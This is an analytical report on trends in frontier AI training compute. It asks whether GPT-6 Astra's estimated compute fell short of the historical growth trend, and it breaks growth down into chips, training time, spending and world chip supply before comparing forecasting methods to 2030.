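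GPT-6 Astra is the trend's first clear miss since the 2024 analysis. Its estimated compute is only 1.9 times that of Grok 4, which came out 14 months earlier, so the record grew 1.7x per year between the two models. It had grown 4.3x per year between Gemini Ultra and Grok 4. If the record had grown 4x to 5x per year from Gemini Ultra onward, it would have reached Astra's level 8 to 11 months sooner. Astra also falls below the forecast that starts from GPT-3, which is 1.8 × 10²⁷ to 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

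Astra also fell short of an earlier forecast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects in its median scenario that training compute will grow 4.6x per year until 2030. Starting from Grok 3, that gives 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by Astra's release, four times Astra's estimated compute. The same scenario projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with 10 in the conservative scenario and 80 in the aggressive one. This count will be hard to check because many of the newest models have no compute estimate.

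### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's own models had departed from the trend a year before Astra. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-5, released that August, probably used less, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier whole-number GPT version had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before it.

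Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, the stage that follows it. Developers then began training reasoning models, which learn in post-training to work through a problem step by step before answering. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less because post-training had used so little compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could instead be trained with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

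OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 or a larger model. But scaling up post-training takes a lot of suitable training data and many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon, partly because Anthropic's models were better at coding. Epoch AI therefore thinks that OpenAI post-trained a smaller model as far as it could in the time available. OpenAI probably still increased its total development compute, since its projected spending on research and development compute went from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

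OpenAI also had too few chips for another hundredfold step. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a late 2025 article on the AI news site Transformer, quotes estimates by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. Such a run would probably have tied up about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and for serving its users.

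Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and developers could not keep up that pace for much more than a year. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It thought training compute would probably return to its earlier trend, "though perhaps not for long". It also acknowledged that data shortages might be a harder limit than it expected.

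The prediction about GPT-6 was right, since Astra's estimated compute is 4.5 times that of GPT-4.5. Growth has not returned to trend so far. Compute grew 2.7x per year from GPT-4.5 to Astra, and only 45-fold over the two generations from GPT-4 to GPT-6. You's forecast, which put a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP no earlier than 2027, fits the outcome better, since Astra's total is just under that level.

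### How far off the Astra estimate could be

Our World in Data gives 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP without an error band or Epoch AI's confidence label. Under Epoch AI's criteria, which Our World in Data reproduces, the label would probably be "likely" or "speculative", because a "confident" estimate depends on disclosed details. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, says OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size.

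The next table shows the probability under each label that Astra's true compute reached the forecast, assuming that the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high and that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Label | 90% interval for Astra (FLOP) | Chance of reaching 4x per year | Chance of reaching 5x per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3.1 × 10²⁶ to 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 10% | 1% |
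| Likely | 9.4 × 10²⁵ to 9.4 × 10²⁷ | 27% | 14% |
| Speculative | 3.0 × 10²⁵ to 2.9 × 10²⁸ | 34% | 24% |

The shortfall is within the error band for a "likely" estimate, so estimation error alone could explain all of it. But the true shortfall could just as easily be larger, and even if the estimate is labeled "speculative", there is about a two-in-three chance that Astra fell below the 4x line.

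Epoch AI's past revisions show that errors of this size occur. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶. In its data to September 2025, the estimate for GPT-4.5 was more than three times higher and the estimate for Grok 3 was about a quarter lower.

The Astra estimate looks reasonable given what OpenAI has revealed about the hardware. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls Astra the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. The GPUs were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* gives the peak speed of such a chip as 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform 10²⁰ FLOP per second and take 109 days to reach 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Leaked data suggest that GPT-4's training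 took a similar time, 90 to 100 days. Reaching the 4x line would have taken about 260 days, or 130 if the chips used 8-bit numbers throughout, which would double their speed. So Astra could have reached the bottom of the forecast range, but the simplest assumptions put it well below that.

### Models that may be missing

Even if the Astra estimate is accurate, the true record may be higher. Epoch AI often infers missing compute figures from test scores, but not for reasoning models, because their scores may relate differently to training compute. Its mid-2025 list of 33 models thought to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP had no compute figure for eight, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had a speculative figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but does not appear in Epoch AI's table of notable models to September 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*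 (2026) acknowledges in a note that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025.

An unlisted model may have used more training compute than Astra. The forum discussion *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model that was "probably" Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. This is a guess, but Anthropic could plausibly afford such a run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the company's compute spending was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and was growing 4x per year, faster than OpenAI's. Even if the record had been 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP when Astra was released, the forecast would have been 1.7 to 3.2 times as high. To match the trend, a missing model would need at least 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice the estimate for Astra.

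### A lasting slowdown or a pause

The record for training compute rises in steps, so it often looks low just before a new model breaks it. No model in Epoch AI's data used more compute than Gemini Ultra for 14 months after its release. By the end of January 2025, the forecast was 5.0 to 6.4 times the record, a bigger gap than Astra's, but Grok 3 closed it within three weeks. Astra's shortfall is harder to explain by timing, because it appears on the day of a new record, when the gap should be small. PaLM is a closer precedent. It fell short of the forecast range on its release in 2022, though by less than Astra, and GPT-4 closed the gap within a year.

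There are also reasons to expect a lasting slowdown. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to complete. It also argues that because these projects are so expensive and their returns so uncertain, investors will prefer to scale up in smaller steps and check the results of each before paying for the next. A 14-month wait for a model less than twice as large fits that account, but it also fits Epoch AI's explanation of GPT-5, that developers temporarily found better uses for their compute.

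OpenAI's total computing power grew about 4x per year in 2024 and 2025, but the largest training run took a smaller share of it. That share can rise again, because final runs are a small part of developers' compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 12% of research and development compute spending at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax, compared with about 10% at OpenAI.

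Growth in the largest known training runs has probably slowed since mid-2025, but the evidence comes mainly from one model and can't show whether the slowdown will last. OpenAI's next large model should be more informative. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said there are plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor. A run on four times as many chips as Astra's, for the same length of time, would use about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would put the record back on the 4x line only if the model came out by about January 2027.

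### Why the top-five trend still shows 5x per year

In November 2026, two months after Astra's release, Epoch AI still put growth among the top five language models at 5x per year, with an interval of 4x to 6x. This is compatible with a slow-growing record, partly because the figure is an average since 2020 and one slow year hardly changes it. If growth had been 5.3x per year from GPT-3 until Grok 4 and then fell to 1.7x, a straight line through all the models, assuming they were evenly spaced in time, would give 4.8x per year, which still rounds to 5x.

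The group's average can also grow faster than the record, but only until other developers catch up with the leader. When Grok 4 came out, the fifth-largest language model in Epoch AI's data was still Gemini Ultra, with a tenth of Grok 4's compute. Any new model above 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have entered the top five, and one close to Grok 4 would have raised the group's average without setting a record.

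The top-five trend also does not track the best models. Epoch AI pointed out in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years since GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute, while the compute of the largest models had grown 5x per year. Some of the largest, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller competitors. Among the leading products alone, compute appeared to level off well before Astra, while the record for training compute was still on trend.

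## What has driven the growth: chips, training time and spending

Training compute is the product of the number of chips, their speed, the training time and utilisation, so the logarithms of these factors add:

log₁₀ compute = log₁₀ (number of chips) + log₁₀ (speed per chip) + log₁₀ (training time) + log₁₀ (utilisation)

The factors' growth rates in orders of magnitude per year therefore add too. Epoch AI fitted a separate exponential trend to each of the first three factors for frontier models released since 2018.

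| Quantity | Growth per year | 80% interval | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x | 0.23 |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x | 0.15 |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x | 0.18 |
| All three multiplied | 3.6x | – | 0.56 |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17x | 3.74x–4.62x | 0.62 |

More chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer training runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest. If the analysis covers the top five models instead of the top ten, the share from more chips rises to 48%. If it starts in 2017 instead of 2018, the estimated growth in chip speed rises to 1.6x per year, perhaps because of the switch away from 32-bit numbers.

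The three growth factors multiply to 3.6x per year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly, mainly because of missing data. With least-squares fits, the two rates would match exactly if every model had a figure for every factor, but some developers disclose the number of chips and not the length of the training run, and others do the reverse. Each trend therefore describes a slightly different set of models. When Epoch AI used only the models with all three figures, the product of the factors grew 4.3x per year, which was not statistically significantly different from 4.2x.

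Utilisation may also have contributed a little. It rose about 1.1x per year (90% interval 1.0x to 1.2x) among the 22 models with utilisation data, but Epoch AI left it out because the sample was small.

### Why the total need not follow a straight line

Curvatures add in the same way as growth rates:

κ of compute = κ of chip numbers + κ of chip speed + κ of training time + κ of utilisation

Training compute grows exponentially only if each factor behind it grows at a constant percentage rate, or if a slowdown in one cancels a speed-up in another. Some cancelling is likely, because a developer that wants a certain amount of compute can use fewer chips for longer. But the changes may not cancel exactly, so the overall growth rate can still change.

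Growth in the number of chips has probably changed the most. The increase from AlexNet's 2 GPUs to the 800 used in Google's architecture search equals 4.5x per year, compared with 1.7x since 2018. The earlier rate is based on only two projects, but a fall of that size would be more than enough to produce the slowdown that Epoch AI found around 2018, and it fits the institute's "compute overhang" explanation.

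### How long a training run can usefully be

Epoch AI found that the training time of the five largest language models has grown 1.4x per year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x), based on 38 models with known or estimated durations. It argues that runs of more than about nine months are wasteful, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms.

A simple model shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and starts training L years before it. The amount of training is proportional to L, but a longer run has to start with older chips and methods. If these improve at a continuous rate r, the effective amount of training is proportional to

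L × e^(−rL)

This is greatest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x per year, meaning that a third of the compute achieves the same result a year later, and that the performance a dollar buys in chips improves 1.35x per year. So

r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40

L = 1/1.40 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

This is also Epoch AI's central estimate, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The limit on run length depends mostly on the speed of algorithmic progress. Progress of 2x per year would raise it to 12 months, and 6x would lower it to under 6 months. Growing budgets would shorten the ideal run further, since a developer that waits can afford more chips, but Epoch AI gives this effect little weight because developers can add new chips partway through a run.

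If training times keep growing at the same rate, they will reach the limit around May 2027. The 90% interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may already have reached it.

OpenAI does not seem to be close to the limit on training time. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra each seem to have been trained for only about 100 days, and Epoch AI assumes 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5. On these rough figures, almost all the growth in compute for OpenAI's largest runs since GPT-4 has come from more and faster chips.

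The simple model may explain this. A run of 109 days, the rough estimate for Astra, already achieves 75% of the maximum effective training. Extending it to the peak at 8.6 months would take 2.4 times as much compute but add only a third to the effective training. Going past the peak also makes little difference, as a 13-month run loses only 9%. Training times could therefore level off gradually, well before nine months, instead of stopping at a sharp limit.

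If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute for top language models would fall from 5x to 3.6x per year (5/1.4), and the doubling time would lengthen from 5.2 to 6.5 months. Training time accounts for more of the growth in the decomposition since 2018, which therefore implies a larger effect, with growth falling from 4.2x to 2.7x per year and the doubling time lengthening from 5.8 to 8.3 months.

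A test for curvature could easily miss such a change at first. If growth fell from 5x to 3.6x in May 2027, a quadratic fitted to data from 2012 to the start of 2030 would have a curvature of only about −0.004. With seven models a year and scatter of 0.4 orders of magnitude, that is little more than one standard error from zero.

Developers could make up the difference with more chips, by building clusters faster or spreading a run across several sites. Based on the breakdown of growth since 2018, the number of chips per run would have to grow 2.6x per year instead of 1.7x. Including the gains from faster chips, the computing power behind the largest runs would have to grow 3.6x per year.

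The largest sites have recently grown almost that fast. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3x per year. It also found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown more slowly over a longer period, by 2.5x per year since 2019.

Existing sites also leave some room for larger training runs. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's H100 chip as a common unit and converts other chips by comparing their peak speeds with 8-bit numbers (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). By this measure, 100,000 of the Blackwell chips used for Astra equal about 250,000 H100s, a sixth of Colossus 2's capacity. New sites take longer, since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

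### Spending and the price of computing power

Compute growth can also be split into growth in spending and growth in the compute each dollar buys. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of training frontier models grew 2.4x per year from 2016 to the end of 2023 (90% interval 2.0x to 2.9x), counting energy and hardware depreciation during the final training run. Using cloud rental prices instead gave 2.5x per year. Excluding models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost is uncertain because Google did not sell them, raised the first estimate to about 3x per year.

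Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5x per year. If compute grows 5x per year, each dollar must buy about 1.4x as much compute as it did the year before. This is close to Epoch AI's finding that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023 (36% to 66%), after adjusting for inflation. The rate is similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well, so it provides 37 times the performance per dollar.

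Chip performance per dollar has improved unevenly. It grew only 6% per year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Training compute does not follow every such jump, because developers keep older chips in use for years, but these uneven gains give no reason to expect its growth to be perfectly exponential.

GPT-6 Astra's likely cost is in line with the slower of the two cost trends. Its estimated compute equals about 660 million H100 hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost about $1.3 billion at $2 an hour, a typical rate in 2024. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million, or roughly twice that at cloud prices. If costs had grown 2.4x per year since then, a model released when Astra was would cost $0.9 billion, or $1.7 billion at cloud prices. Growth of 3.5x per year would put the cost above $3 billion even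 without using cloud prices.

These figures understate how much money a large run requires, because somebody has to buy the hardware first. GPT-4's chips, servers and networking cost about $800 million, 20 times the amount charged to the run. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so cloud companies pay most of this upfront cost.

The cloud companies may not be able to keep raising their spending at the recent pace for much longer. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings or outside finance. Developers are still planning very large purchases, however. Anthropic intends to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026).

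### World chip supply

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x per year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew about 6x, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI notes that signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its Rubin chips but had not recorded any sales of them by the end of July 2026.

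Spending and prices imply a growth rate of about 2.5x per year. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% per year, and the amount of compute a dollar buys has been growing by 49% per year (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5).

The total stock of chips has grown faster than sales. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the stock had grown 3.3x per year since 2022. But if sales keep growing 2.5x per year, the stock's growth will slow toward that rate. For example, suppose buyers add 2 units to a stock of 1, tripling it. The next year they add 5 units, and the stock grows 2.7x, to 8. The year after that they add 12.5, and it grows 2.6x.

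Training compute has grown much faster than supply because the largest runs have taken an increasing share of the world's chips:

training compute = world computing power × developer's share × run's share of the developer's chips × training time × utilisation

The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3x per year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. The training compute of top language models has grown 5x per year since 2020. Longer training runs account for a factor of 1.4x per year, which leaves 5 / (2.3 × 1.4) ≈ 1.6x per year unexplained by either longer runs or the growth in Nvidia's total computing power. If utilisation stayed about the same, the share of that computing power used for a typical top training run rose roughly fourteenfold in six years. That growth must eventually end because the share cannot exceed 100%.

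There is still room for the developers' share to grow. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. Adding Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI (now SpaceXAI) probably still left the total under half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these later estimates for the same date:

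| Developer | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were in operation. The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because it is uncertain how each company divides its chips between its AI lab and its other businesses.

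OpenAI and Anthropic could run out of room to increase their share of the world's computing power within a few years. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the world total grew only 2.5x per year, they would reach 80% in about three years.

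After that, the leading developers' computing power could grow only as fast as the world's total. To keep growth at 4x per year, chip buyers would have to increase their spending 4/1.49 = 2.7x per year. Epoch AI expects annual spending to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and thinks it could keep growing that fast only if AI dramatically accelerated the whole economy.

Even then, a developer could keep increasing the size of a single run for a while by using a larger share of its chips. Astra's 250,000 H100-equivalents were about 15% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and a smaller percentage of what it had by the time of the run. Using the whole fleet would allow a run about seven times as large, but that increase could happen only once. If training time, utilisation, the run's share of the developer's chips and the developer's share of world supply all stopped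 rising, training compute would grow at the same rate as world supply. At 2.5x per year, it would double every nine months.

### Other uses for the same chips

A developer can't devote most of its chips to one run, because it also needs them for research and for serving users. In 2024, OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development and $1.8 billion on running models for users. Final training runs accounted for about 7% of the total.

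The balance of compute spending shifted towards serving users in 2025. OpenAI's compute spending grew to $16.3 billion that year, and Epoch AI estimates that the company divided its compute roughly evenly between research and development and serving users. If spending followed the same split, research and development spending, which includes final training runs, grew only about 1.6x, while spending on users grew about 4.5x. But serving users also brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

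Much of the research compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the developer never releases. Cottier and colleagues assumed, mostly from evidence on GPT-3 and similar models, that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run. That puts the final run at 25% to 83% of the total. The more recent figures of 10% to 23% for three companies suggest the share has fallen, but they aren't directly comparable because they cover everything a company spends on research and are in dollars instead of FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of the FLOP is probably somewhat higher.

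A company at the frontier also has good reasons to experiment, since it has many plausible research directions to test, while followers can copy what works. Experiments can reduce the compute needed for the final training run, as they did when OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

Reinforcement learning takes chip time from pre-training within the final run, and it gets fewer FLOP from the same chips. In their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training but only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, because generating attempts uses chips less efficiently. If a developer moved half of a run's chip time from pre-training at 25% utilisation to reinforcement learning at 12.5%, the run would perform 25% fewer operations on the same chips in the same time. This shift could reverse the small upward trend in utilisation and slow the growth of recorded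 compute, even if developers kept adding chips at the same rate.

AI hardware is improving faster at serving users than at raw arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while computing power grew 2.6x. The first measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which matter more when a model is generating text. If demand stayed the same, developers could serve it with fewer chips and use the rest for training. But demand grew so quickly that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in early 2026.

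## Projecting future compute when curvature is near zero

The simplest way to project training compute is to start from the largest known run and assume a constant growth rate. GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 5x per year, compute would grow about 935-fold in the 4.25 years from the end of September 2026 to the end of 2030, reaching 8.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The table compares this with slower rates.

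| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | End of 2030 (FLOP) | First run of 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | Top five language models since 2020 | 8.8 × 10²⁹ | August 2029 |
| 4.2x | Frontier models after the 2018 break | 4.2 × 10²⁹ | January 2030 |
| 3.6x | 5x, if training runs stop getting longer | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | May 2030 |
| 2.5x | Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 4.6 × 10²⁸ | November 2031 |
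| 1.7x | Record growth from Grok 4 to Astra | 9.0 × 10²⁷ | Mid-2035 |

The 2.5x row assumes that the largest runs grow only as fast as chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of the institute's findings, still listed that rate for chip sales in November 2026. When growth is fast, a change in the growth rate affects the projected amount of compute more than the date a run reaches a given size. If compute grows 4.2x a year instead of 5x, it is half as large at the end of 2030, but the first run of 10²⁹ FLOP comes only about four months later.

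### How far a straight line can miss

Each row of the table assumes that the growth rate stays constant from now on. Suppose instead that the true path has curvature κ, and an analyst fits a straight line to T years of evenly spaced data. With time measured from the middle of the period, the line cannot follow the term (κ/2)t². Over the period t² averages T²/12 and is uncorrelated with t, so least squares gets the mid-period growth rate right and shifts the whole line by (κ/2)(T²/12). The gap between the path and the line is then (κ/2)(t² − T²/12). At h years past the end of the data, t = T/2 + h, so

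miss = (κ/2) × [(T/2 + h)² − T²/12] = κ × (T²/12 + Th/2 + h²/2)

in orders of magnitude. The T²/12 term is the gap that already exists when the data end. The Th/2 term comes from extending a mid-period growth rate that is out of date by then, and the h²/2 term from further changes during the forecast. For 14 years of data and a forecast 4.25 years ahead, the three terms are 16.3, 29.8 and 9.0, so the line misses by 55κ.

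Even if a test estimates the curvature κ at exactly zero, its 95% interval is ±0.011 with 100 independent models and scatter of 0.4 OOM, and ±0.032 with 14 record-setting models. The table shows how far off a straight-line projection could be at the edge of each interval.

| Years ahead | Miss (OOM) | Factor, 100 models | Factor, 14 record models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24κ | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 32κ | 2.3 | 11 |
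| 4.25 | 55κ | 4.0 | 58 |
| 10 | 136κ | 32 | 23,000 |

With 100 models, curvature too small to detect means that actual compute could be anywhere from 2 × 10²⁹ to 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP when the projection is 8.8 × 10²⁹. An analyst who assumed zero curvature would report a much narrower range. The ordinary 95% interval for the fitted line at the end of 2030 is only a factor of 1.7 either way, because 100 models determine the average growth rate so precisely. Ten years ahead, undetected curvature leaves a thousandfold range even with the larger sample.

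Dropping old data increases the possible error. With ten years of data at the same seven models a year, the miss falls to 39κ, but the interval for κ widens to ±0.025, so the possible error at the end of 2030 rises from a factor of 4 to nearly 10. With five years of data, the factor exceeds 1,000. Nobody expects errors that large, but ruling them out requires information from outside the data, such as budgets and construction plans.

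The record series probably has some curvature. A straight line on the logarithmic chart from AlexNet to Astra rises 4.6x per year and reaches 6.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2030. A parabola that also passes through GPT-3 has a κ of −0.03. Its growth has already slowed to 2.8x per year and keeps slowing, so it reaches only 4.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then. A kinked line through the same three models, with its break at GPT-3, keeps growing at 3.5x per year and reaches about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The kinked line and the parabola fit equally well but differ more than fourfold by the end of 2030. The parabola is unsuitable for projections far beyond 2030 because it peaks in 2041 and then falls.

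### Starting from the latest value

Forecasters also have to choose a starting point. Growth of 4x to 5x per year from Gemini Ultra gives 8 × 10²⁹ to 3.8 × 10³⁰ FLOP at the end of 2030. The same growth rates from Astra give 3.4 × 10²⁹ to 8.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The higher range is right if Astra's shortfall was a temporary deviation from a fixed trend, and the lower range is right if later models never make up that shortfall.

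The random walk with drift that Farmer and Lafond prefer for technology forecasts treats all past deviations as permanent. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the average yearly change. Its error has two sources, because future shocks accumulate and the average change is itself only an estimate:

variance of forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, and m is the number of yearly changes used to compute the average. Even a perfect estimate of the average would not remove the first term.

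From AlexNet to Astra, m is 14 and average growth is 4.6x per year, so the central forecast for the end of 2030 is again 6.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If K is 0.2 OOM, the standard error is 0.47 OOM, and the 95% interval runs from 6 × 10²⁸ to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a factor of about 10 either way.

The shocks may well be larger. Among the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, those that improved faster also had bigger yearly shocks. Farmer and Lafond fitted this relationship in two ways, and extending the fits to growth of 4.6x per year gives a K of 0.3 or 0.5 OOM. This is a rough guide at best, because training compute is not a unit cost and has grown faster than any technology in their sample improved. But a K of 0.3 would widen the interval to a factor of more than 30.

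Farmer and Lafond tested their method by forecasting from many past dates. For each date, they estimated the average change over the previous five years and used it to forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts in total. The errors grew with the horizon about as their theory predicted, once they allowed for positive correlation between shocks in neighbouring years, which widens the intervals further. Some of the technologies had clear breaks in trend, so the test covers that risk too.

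A forecast that starts from the latest value carries forward any error in that value. If Astra used three times its estimated compute, the random-walk forecast for 2030 would rise 4.2-fold, because both the starting point and the average change would go up. The forecast from a line fitted to 100 models would rise by only about 7%. Because each model has so little effect on the fitted line, the line would also take years to reflect a real slowdown.

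### Forecasts built on limits

Another approach is to ask what would stop the growth. Lohn and Musser used OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time to work out when the largest model would become unaffordable. They assumed Google's cloud prices and chips running at full speed, so that 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP cost about $450. At constant prices, the largest model would have cost more than the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. Halving the price of compute every two years postponed the second date only to May 2027. Chip supply would also have limited growth, since by December 2025 training one model would have occupied every accelerator in every data centre for three years.

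They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might already have broken. They were right, since continuing it to September 2026 would have required about 10,000 times Astra's compute. But their argument ruled out only one very fast growth rate. A slower exponential could continue past every date on their list at a fraction of the cost, and the record for training compute has grown about 3,000-fold since GPT-3. They had expected progress to depend much less on scale. Compute also became cheaper. At the price they used, Astra would have cost $4.9 billion, nearly four times its cost at a typical 2024 rental rate.

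Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each of several constraints would allow. It assumed that runs would last two to nine months and that one developer could gather 10% to 40% of the relevant power and chips. The last column shows the growth from Astra needed to reach the estimated ranges by the end of 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Growth per year from Astra |
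|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1.7x to 3.9x |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2.1x to 6.1x |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 3.0x to 7.5x |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 2.7x to 18x |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 6.7x to 15x |

Growth of 5x per year would require more power than one campus could supply, but it stays within or below the other ranges. Overall, Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power the first constraint to bind. It did not try to settle whether anyone would pay for them.

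The power estimate depends heavily on assumptions about energy efficiency and training time. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and drew 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Under these assumptions, the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. If it lasted about 100 days instead of three times Llama's 72, it would need about twice as much power.

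So far compute has kept close to this path. If compute grew at a constant rate from Llama 3.1 405B's level in July 2024 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2030, it would reach about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2026, slightly below Astra's level. The close match is partly luck, because Llama 3.1 405B was not the largest model at the time. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 from Astra's level, compute would have to grow 3.5x per year.

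Data centre construction is not yet holding growth below 5x per year. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could perform 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month. At that rate, the site could have matched Astra's compute in about two months. Lee expected another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. That site could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, more than twice what a training run would need by then if compute grew 5x per year from Astra.

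Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, predicted that continued growth of 4x to 5x per year was not only feasible but likely, with the largest run reaching about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. It extrapolated the trend by default, then looked for reasons it might fail. It found that investment was the biggest uncertainty, since the hardware for such a run would cost about $200 billion.

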